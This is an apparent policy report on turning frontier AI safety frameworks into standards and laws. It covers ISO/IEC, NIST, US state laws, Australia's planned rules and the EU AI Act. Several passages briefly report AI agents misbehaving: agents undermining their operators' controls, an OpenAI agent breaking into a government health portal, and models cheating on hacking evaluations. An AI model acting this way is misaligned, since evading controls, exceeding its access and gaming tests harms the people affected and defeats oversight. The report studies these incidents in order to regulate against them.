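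Frameworks contain more detail on safeguards than the standards do, but the standards are better on how to choose between them. Anthropic's framework, for example, attached a defined set of measures to each level of capability. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing about safety, puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. For the hacking model, this would mean trying to keep the dangerous ability out of the model before relying on a filter, and using a filter before relying on a warning in the terms of service. Even this first step can fail, as AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective but might not withstand later retraining by somebody else.

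Meta's framework was more explicit about stopping than the standards, because it linked its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 lets an organisation choose among responses such as doing nothing further, collecting more information or reducing the risk. Frameworks also covered outside testing, and some covered the reporting of serious incidents. General risk standards seldom cover either. However, the standards make top managers accountable and require them to provide enough resources, which most frameworks omit or leave vague.

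Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that a future standard would contain capability thresholds and an explanation of the risk each one represents. It would also list the possible decisions in advance, including withholding a model, and specify who makes them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders can make such comparisons without waiting for a formal standard. But they can only score what a company has written, so a well-drafted framework that nobody follows would score higher than good practice that the company has not described.

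### Projects under way

The most direct attempt to turn safety frameworks into a standard is a US project, INCITS 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join it. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited US developer of information technology standards. The project is to produce a framework for identifying, treating and otherwise managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including its possible use in creating cyber and biological threats.

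Six weeks later, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the programme for the conference in Denver, called the framework "newly approved". This probably means that the project had been approved, since ANSI had only just invited people to help write the text. If the work took as long as an ISO standard, it would finish between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029.

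According to the programme, the framework will also draw on the risk-management processes that leading developers have published. This should save time and keep the standard close to what companies can do. But it could also give official approval to the gaps in those processes, such as thresholds with no stated link to the likelihood of harm. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, promised that the standard would help risk management keep pace with the technology. Whether it also makes developers more careful will depend on how far the other participants can push for stricter terms than the developers already use.

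The ISO/IEC 42119-8 project concerns the testing of generative AI, so it deals with a system's behaviour more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO and IEC also have a preliminary item on the safety of AI models. A preliminary item lets a committee explore a subject before anyone formally proposes a standard, so it is much further from publication than a draft.

Work on security has a firmer basis, because engineers were protecting networks and data long before the first language models. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, covers AI security in EN 304 223. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work together on compatible AI security standards and to look for areas that need international ones, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Secure servers protect a developer's model from theft, but whether the developer should release it to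 paying customers is a separate question.

Government institutes are working outside the formal standards process. On 12 October 2026, AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it plans to develop them with industry and others. The document is a plan for further work and has no formal status as a standard, but it could supply the technical detail that a standards committee lacks.

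In the United States, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices that month for incidents during AI training and testing, about five months after a NIST workshop on the subject. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they cover agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. The practices address the attack on Hugging Face much more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but they came out three months after it, and no formal body has voted on them.

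### Fast-track procedures

ISO and IEC can already shorten their process by taking a document from another organisation. Under the fast-track procedure, an existing standard skips the early committee stages and goes to a vote of national bodies. Outside groups can also write publicly available specifications and submit them for approval by a similar route. The vote takes 12 weeks, less than one four-month doubling, so the procedure itself need not be too slow.

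But someone has to write a standard before it can take the fast track. IEEE 7000 took that route in 2022, after IEEE had spent about five years developing it. The fast track saves little time if the drafting is slow, and a text that a few companies wrote in a month could be one-sided.

Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes receive less rigorous scrutiny and so increase the risk that companies will capture the process. For example, the office file format ISO/IEC 29500 came through the fast track from another standards group, and Microsoft had developed the original format. It failed its first vote in 2007, but the national bodies that held it up had to examine a nearly finished text instead of shaping it from the beginning. The countries least able to send experts would have the most trouble finding flaws in a frontier AI standard in 12 weeks.

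### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is running a pilot that aims to save time at the start of the process. It chooses a subject, collects comments on an outline, and writes a "zero draft" that is as complete as possible. It then submits the draft to a standards body, which can start from a full text. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) announced the pilot in March 2025.

NIST first offered four subjects and took up two of them, documentation and testing, according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. NIST released the public draft on documentation in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. The next version may be the last before submission. NIST had published an outline on testing by September 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum commented on it.

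The first public draft therefore took about 16 months, enough for four doublings at the assumed rate. If a standards body then needed another 18 months, the whole process would take at least 34 months. A good draft could shorten the formal stage, but no zero draft has yet gone through that stage, so there is no evidence of how much time the method saves. The first draft also covers templates for describing datasets and models to the public, a less contentious subject than a limit on hacking ability would be.

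The pilot makes it easier to take part, because a small charity can email comments to NIST without spending 18 months learning committee procedure. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that consultations like this would not give them real influence, because only full members can defend a point when the committee rewrites the text. The drafts would be more useful to them if NIST published its reasons for rejecting comments, so that their allies on the committee could raise the objections again.

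### Standards that refer to updatable tests

The most promising remedy is to keep the formal standard general and have it refer to a separate technical specification that experts can revise quickly. ISO standards already allow this. When a standard cites another document without specifying a date, the latest edition applies, so a new test can come into force without a new vote on the standard. If the citation does specify a date, only that edition applies.

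For the model that can hack, the two documents might divide the work like this:

| In the standard, revised every few years | In the specification, revised every few months |
|---|---|
| Test hacking ability before release and after major updates | The set of tasks, and ways to detect cheating |
| Give the model enough computing power to show what it can do | The minimum computing budget |
| Withhold the model if it exceeds the limit | The limit |
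| Have someone outside the development team check the result | The evidence that person must see |

Recent work by AISI illustrates why the entries on the right need frequent revision. In 2026 it found that tests often limit an agent's computing power, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. In July it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A dangerous model could pass a test that did not account for either problem, and developers should not have to keep using such a test until the next five-yearly review.

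The faster layer has precedents outside AI. ANSI (2026) describes a provisional process at the National Electrical Manufacturers Association that gets technical guidance to the market quickly and then lets it proceed to full consensus. At the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, programmers write specifications with their usual tools and can later submit them to ISO and IEC. A hacking test could start this way and become part of a formal standard if it proved durable.

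Frequent revision has drawbacks. A developer may train a model for months and then find that the test has changed, so it needs advance notice of changes unless they address urgent dangers. A company that disliked a limit could also lobby for a looser one, and a group run by developers might agree without consulting anyone else. The formal standard could guard against this by requiring whoever maintains the specification to publish the reasons for each change, hear objections from outsiders, and give most votes to people who do not work for developers. Those rules would need revision far less often than a hacking test, so even a slow committee could write them well.

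## How does a voluntary standard acquire legal or commercial force?

A voluntary standard acquires legal force when a legislature, regulator or court attaches consequences to following or ignoring it. It acquires commercial force when customers, insurers or government buyers refuse to deal with companies that do not follow it. For frontier AI, both kinds of force are still weak. US state laws mostly require developers to describe how they use standards, without specifying which standard to use, and customers seem to care more about data protection than about dangerous capabilities.

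### Citation in a law

A law can require people to follow a standard. Many American towns do this with the National Electrical Code, a standard for safe wiring published by the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit. An electrician who ignores the code there breaks the law, and the town gets hundreds of pages of technical rules without having to write them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for something similar for frontier AI. In a June 2026 essay, he compared models to aircraft and argued that the government should block the release of any model that fell short of "high standards of safety" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, legislative analysis, 2026). Such a law would need to cite a standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 would be unsuitable because it sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

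Existing state laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A company could probably comply by explaining that it had considered the standards and adopted none.

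However, a developer must also comply with its own framework, so a promise there to follow a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty. If the framework promises an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for all model development and the company leaves out one research team, California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, such as saying that the framework is "informed by" the standard. The company can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. And for any company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

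SB 53 offers a more direct way for voluntary federal guidance to become binding, but only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's own, which normally give developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. The incident practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026 might become binding in this way if their reporting terms were strict enough. A standard from ISO or IEEE could not qualify by itself, because the provision covers only federal documents.

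New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they incorporate standards. That should make it harder for developers to comply with a single sentence, but they still choose the standard.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)), but it is the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). An Attorney General has to learn of a broken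 promise before suing over it, and an annual audit could uncover one much sooner. However, a developer that promises little will still have few commitments for an auditor to check.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, which could include minimum safety measures. Such a law would be much closer to the electrical code than anything the three states have passed.

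### Which edition the law cites

A legislature that cites a standard can name a fixed edition or refer to whatever edition is current. With a fixed edition, lawmakers keep control, but the law can fall behind. For example, the 2017 US federal rules on accessible technology cite the 2008 version (2.0) of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the guidelines, has since published versions 2.1 and 2.2, but neither automatically changed the rules.

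If a law refers to whichever edition of a standard is current, the standards body can change what the law requires without asking the legislature. Courts in some American states have struck down such references because they hand legislative power to a private group.

The choice would matter greatly for a limit on hacking ability. Suppose a state bans the release of any model that exceeds the limit set in a published test, which is 20 of 100 tasks. A year later, the group that maintains the test finds that models can cheat on half the tasks and replaces them. If the law cited a fixed edition, developers could keep using the flawed test until the legislature acted, whereas the new tasks would apply at once if it cited the current edition. But the group could then also loosen the law by raising the limit to 40 tasks, so developers could weaken the law themselves if they controlled the group.

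Even when a law cites a fixed version of a standard, if that standard refers to an updatable test specification, the law's practical meaning will change with every revision of the specification. Lawmakers who want to keep control therefore also have to check the standard's own references.

An agency could approve each new edition of a standard before it took legal effect, which would normally be faster than passing a new law. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will only advise. From January 2027, it must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", taking account of accepted national and international standards, but the legislature would still have to make any change.

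### A defence for companies that follow a standard

A law can protect companies that follow a standard without requiring them to follow it. Ohio passed such a law for data security in 2018. A business there has a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

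Texas has a similar provision for AI. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The Act names the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, so NIST, a federal agency, can change the terms of the defence by publishing a new edition. But the Act mainly prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, so the defence gives a developer little reason to test whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

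Colorado's 2024 AI Act would also have offered a defence, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 among the acceptable frameworks. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June. The replacement law focuses on telling people about automated decisions that affect them, and complying with it is no defence under other laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

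Whether following a standard should give a developer a legal defence depends on what the standard requires. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 42001, approve the release of a model that can attack hospitals, and then cite its compliance records in its defence if the hospitals sued. California's lawmakers became more cautious about this kind of protection as they revised SB 813. In an early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certificate from a private organisation would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. In the law as enacted, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

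### Evidence of reasonable care

Courts can also consider standards when no law mentions them. In a negligence case, the injured person must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard can help the court decide what reasonable care required.

A defendant can follow common practice and still lose. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy after they lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

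Suppose criminals use a new model to disable a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers could point out that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an assessment of foreseeable misuse and that the developer never carried one out. The argument would be stronger if most other developers followed the standard. The developer might reply that it was certified under the standard, but that would not prove the release was reasonable. The hospital would also have to prove that better procedures would have prevented the attack, which would be hard if the criminals could have used another company's model.

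SB 813 may eventually give courts better evidence. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. But no developer has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A June 2026 draft would have created a state commission to write its own minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law does not include the commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that AI safety groups supported that draft and technology trade associations opposed it.

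A companion law, AB 1405, places firmer duties on auditors than SB 813 places on developers. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors must tell the state which standards they apply, such as those of ISO or NIST, and follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This last requirement has no effect where no such standard exists, as is the case for many tests of dangerous capabilities.

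AB 1405 also gives legal weight to a professional society's code of conduct. Licensed accountants count as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The state accountancy board can investigate those who break the rules. ACM's Code has no comparable role for the engineers who build the models.

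The state laws differ in how much force they give to standards:

| Law | Start date | Treatment of standards |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Mentioned: developers describe how they use them, and must keep any promise in their framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mentioned: developers describe their use in detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Mentioned, on the California and New York model; the law requires an audit |
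| California SB 813 | January 2027 | Slightly rewarded: an audit can serve as evidence in court |
| California AB 1405 | January 2029 for the ban on unregistered auditors | Required of auditors where appropriate standards exist |
| Texas's AI governance act | January 2026 | Rewarded: a defence in some cases |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Never | Would have rewarded them, but Colorado repealed the act |

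### Australia's planned AI Standards

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would make safety and security rules for frontier AI compulsory through its planned "Australian AI Standards". The immediate cause was an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

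Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* reports that an Australian government office is coordinating the design of these standards, in consultation with industry and trading partners. They are not technical standards in the strict sense, despite the name, and the government intends to pass legislation to enforce them. Australia's existing Voluntary AI Safety Standard, by contrast, is not binding.

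Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties for frontier companies operating in the country:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
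- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, officials told Information Age (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked the government to define the skills assessors must have. Professional societies may be more useful here than in disciplining individual members, since a legal duty to allow evaluation achieves little if the evaluators cannot do the work.

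The announcement came without a draft law or a start date. The government had not decided which companies and models the rules would cover, what counted as a serious risk or a reportable incident, how quickly companies would have to report, or how large the penalties would be. It had also not explained how evaluators would get access to a company's models while protecting its secrets. The last of the six duties again raises the problem of current editions. A company's obligations could change whenever somebody updated the standards, and the government did not specify who that would be.

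A parliamentary committee has since added detail in its final report, which proposes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would spare companies a separate evaluation in every country, but Australia would depend on foreign institutes having enough access. The report's 46 recommendations do not change the law.

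### Government purchasing

A government can give a standard commercial force through its own spending. The American accessibility rules apply to technology that federal agencies buy or use, so a software company that wants federal customers has to make its product accessible to blind people. Because the company has little reason to build a less accessible version for everyone else, private buyers may get accessible software without asking for it.

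Governments could treat AI the same way, by buying frontier models only from developers that hold a certificate or pass a particular test. Officials could often write this requirement into a contract without a new law. The requirement would work best for the product's behaviour, such as how well an agent protects confidential files, and less well for risks that arise before a sale, because a contract for one model need not cover a more capable model that the developer is testing internally.

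Purchasing can also weaken a safety rule. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A federal agency seeking early access to a model could agree to terms that displace part of the California law. An agency that urgently needs the best available model also has little leverage to insist on a standard that the developer does not want to follow.

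### Customers and insurers

Customers have spread many management standards by making them a condition of doing business. In the 1990s, for example, the big American car manufacturers required their suppliers to follow QS-9000, a set of quality requirements built on ISO 9001. The suppliers had little choice, because the manufacturers could buy parts elsewhere.

There are early signs of the same pressure in AI. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask their AI suppliers whether they comply with SB 53. The laws help these customers because the published frameworks give them something specific to ask about.

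But in frontier AI, the balance of power between suppliers and customers is almost the reverse of that in the car industry. A few developers sell to a huge number of customers. If a customer that provides 0.1% of a developer's revenue leaves over a missing certificate, the developer will barely notice. The customer may have to rewrite its software for another model, which may be less capable and may come from a developer that doesn't have the certificate either.

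Customers of a general-purpose model also want different things from it. A hospital may worry about wrong doses, and a school about unsuitable content. Neither has much reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid. OpenAI's certificates fit this explanation because they cover data protection, and a failure there would harm its customers. If OpenAI had stood to lose much business because Anthropic held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, OpenAI would probably have obtained one too.

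Having few sellers could become an advantage if large buyers acted together. The cloud companies that resell models, for example, could demand the same test from every developer and would only have to persuade a handful. But some of these companies also build models or invest in the developers, so they may not want to demand one.

Insurers have a stronger reason to care about accidents, because they pay for them. In the 1890s, when the spread of electric wiring was causing expensive fires, American fire insurers supported the new Underwriters Laboratories. Its tests helped insurers tell safe equipment from dangerous, and its mark is still common on electrical goods. Insurers could similarly charge frontier AI developers less if they followed a good safety standard.

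To do this, the insurer needs to know how much the standard reduces losses. Fires were frequent enough for insurers to measure that, but catastrophes caused by AI are not. Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes model policies for American insurers, has offered wording for general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. Insurers also have no financial reason to demand safeguards against losses above a policy's limit. If a policy covers up to $100 million and an accident costs $1 billion, which is about where SB 53 begins to count property damage as a catastrophe, the insurer pays a tenth of the loss.

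### Trade law

World trade rules give international standards some force over governments. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). When a member writes compulsory rules for products, it must use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, rules that follow the standard for such an aim are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

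Peru used Article 2.4 against the European Union over tinned fish. EU law allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru showed that the standard would work for the EU's aims of informing consumers and ensuring fair competition, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its law on the standard.

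An influential document does not always qualify as an international standard under WTO rules. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a definition of "dolphin-safe" was not an international standard because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A specification written by a closed group of AI developers would probably fail for a similar reason, while an ISO/IEC standard would be a much stronger candidate.

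Suppose a country banned products containing models that exceeded a limit on hacking ability. A developer's home government might complain that the country should have relied on ISO/IEC 42001. The country could answer that a management standard with no limit is an ineffective way to keep dangerous models off the market. This argument would be good today but weaker if ISO and IEC later published a standard with a lenient limit, because the country might then have to justify its stricter limit. An international standard can therefore discourage strict rules as well as lax ones, so developers have another reason to care what it contains.

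The agreement also covers only goods, but most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a weaker provision on international standards, and it is unsettled how trade law would classify a model. Enforcement is uncertain too. The Appellate Body has had no judges since 2020, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. Article 2.4 also applies only to governments that choose to regulate, so a country with no rules for frontier AI can ignore international standards on the subject, as can the developers based there.

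## How has the EU's use of standards under the AI Act worked?

The EU has used standards more ambitiously than any US state, but very slowly. Its AI Act offers companies a legal benefit for following certain European standards. When those standards were late, the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support. By late October 2026, the European Commission had given legal effect to only one, on quality management. It had not requested any standard on frontier models, which a voluntary code of practice covers instead.

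### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

Apart from bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI products apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include software for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, but the Act describes these duties only in general terms.

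EU product laws have worked this way since 1985, with "essential requirements" in the law and the technical details in standards. The European Commission set out the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular legal duties. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.
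2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies collect public comments on each draft, in what CEN and CENELEC call an enquiry, and then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
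6. Under Article 40 of the Act, anyone who follows the cited standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity with the legal duties it covers.

The presumption matters because it shifts the burden of proof. The authorities must show that the hiring company's risk management is not good enough, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ, whereas the company would otherwise have to convince them that it is. The standard remains voluntary, so a company may comply with the Act in some other way.

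Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers and neither vote nor draft the text. Their main power comes when they review the standard. According to their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. ISO/IEC 42001 would measure up poorly against this checklist because it lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

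Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows those specifications gets the same presumption.

### Why the ISO/IEC standards were not enough

The Commission considered citing ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, for Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality-management system, but ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. Citing existing international standards could have saved Europe years.

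ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act must protect individuals.

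Article 9, on risk management, illustrates the difference. Suppose the hiring software handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly gives low scores to 2,000 people with career gaps, many of whom had been ill. Hardly any of them find out why they got no interview. Ten complain, and the company settles for €5,000 each. If the company measures the problem against its own objectives, it may decide to tolerate the €50,000 loss. A measure of harm to people's health, safety and rights would count all 2,000 cases of possible discrimination, which are no less serious when the applicant doesn't complain.

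The contrast is slightly less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also covers harm to individuals and societies, though each company judges that harm by its own criteria. Under Article 9, the hiring company must reduce the risk and test the software against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. The Joint Research Centre wants standards to require documented evidence that the company has found all the relevant foreseeable risks and that its remedies work.

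However, it does not expect a standard to prescribe remedies or an accuracy threshold for every system. A company that follows a harmonised standard on risk management may therefore still have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many. The improvement is that the company would have to justify that limit by the effect on applicants, and an authority could challenge it.

The JRC brief is less critical of ISO and IEC's work on other subjects. It says their planned taxonomy of AI transparency could be a "solid foundation", and that some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family should be useful for cybersecurity, though not against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data. Even ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses that a European standard could borrow. JTC 21's 2024 programme listed 37 activities, some of which simply adopted international standards.

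### More than three years for the first standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law, to give the committee a head start. The main dates since then are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request |
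| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on a faster procedure |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices |

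Official accounts differ on the deadline in the second request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, gives August 2026. The committee missed both deadlines for most of its standards, since it had finished only EN 18286 by October 2026.

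The secretariat said the work was delayed because the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never written a standard before. The last reason matches what interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi about the drawbacks of bringing in newcomers. The Joint Research Centre adds that members often struggled to agree even on what each standard should cover. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and still found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

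In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures they called exceptional and temporary. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments on each. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* argues that the process stays open because everyone can still take part in the enquiry. It says the boards consulted consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups before deciding.

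This defence is only partly convincing. A charity could point out during the enquiry that a draft ignores disabled applicants, and still see the standard published unchanged, with its comment saved for a later edition. Until then, companies could rely on the first edition. The experts who were already active were probably those whose employers could pay for their time. But companies and regulators would also have suffered if the standards had arrived after the duties began, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard.

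The EU delayed parts of the Act despite the faster procedure. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. To give time for standards and other support, the law moved the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). People whom hiring software ranks during the 16-month delay therefore lack the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

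The Commission could have written common specifications instead. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write any, because it valued the consensus of industry and society. It preferred to consider guidance, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Companies have now seen that a late standard can delay the law. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that would rather meet the duties later, so those companies have an incentive to slow the work. There is no sign that anyone did so deliberately, and companies also want the legal certainty that a standard brings. But the fallback would put more pressure on the committee to finish if its members expected the Commission to use it.

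### What EN 18286 does for a company

EN 18286 sets out how providers of AI systems can set up and maintain a quality-management system that meets the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. This first standard took about 38 months from the original request to adoption, and the Commission took another three to review and cite it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from an Irish law firm, confirms that the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17.

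EN 18286 changes less for the hiring company than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in announcing that "this standard changes everything". If the company follows the standard, the authorities must presume that it has a proper system for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its software. The company still has to prove that its training data are representative and that the software is accurate, because those duties fall under other articles, and the standards for them are not finished.

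A quality-management system is still worth having. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify, and expects it to strengthen safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 ties a company's procedures to a law that an authority can enforce. But both are process standards, and the Commission cited EN 18286 first because it was ready first. The harder standards, on matters such as data, bias and risk, will show whether JTC 21 can agree on what a product must achieve.

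Nobody has yet tested the presumption in a dispute, because Article 17 does not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027. Companies have almost 14 months between the citation and that date to implement the standard, more than they would have had under the original timetable.

### A code of practice for frontier models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, including those from frontier developers. All providers of such models must document them and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the postponement did not affect them.

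Article 40 would allow a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Its requests to CEN and CENELEC covered only high-risk systems. Those standards will matter to frontier developers indirectly, since the Joint Research Centre expects them to cover high-risk products that contain a general-purpose model. If the hiring company built its software on a frontier model, it would need information from the model's developer to follow the standards.

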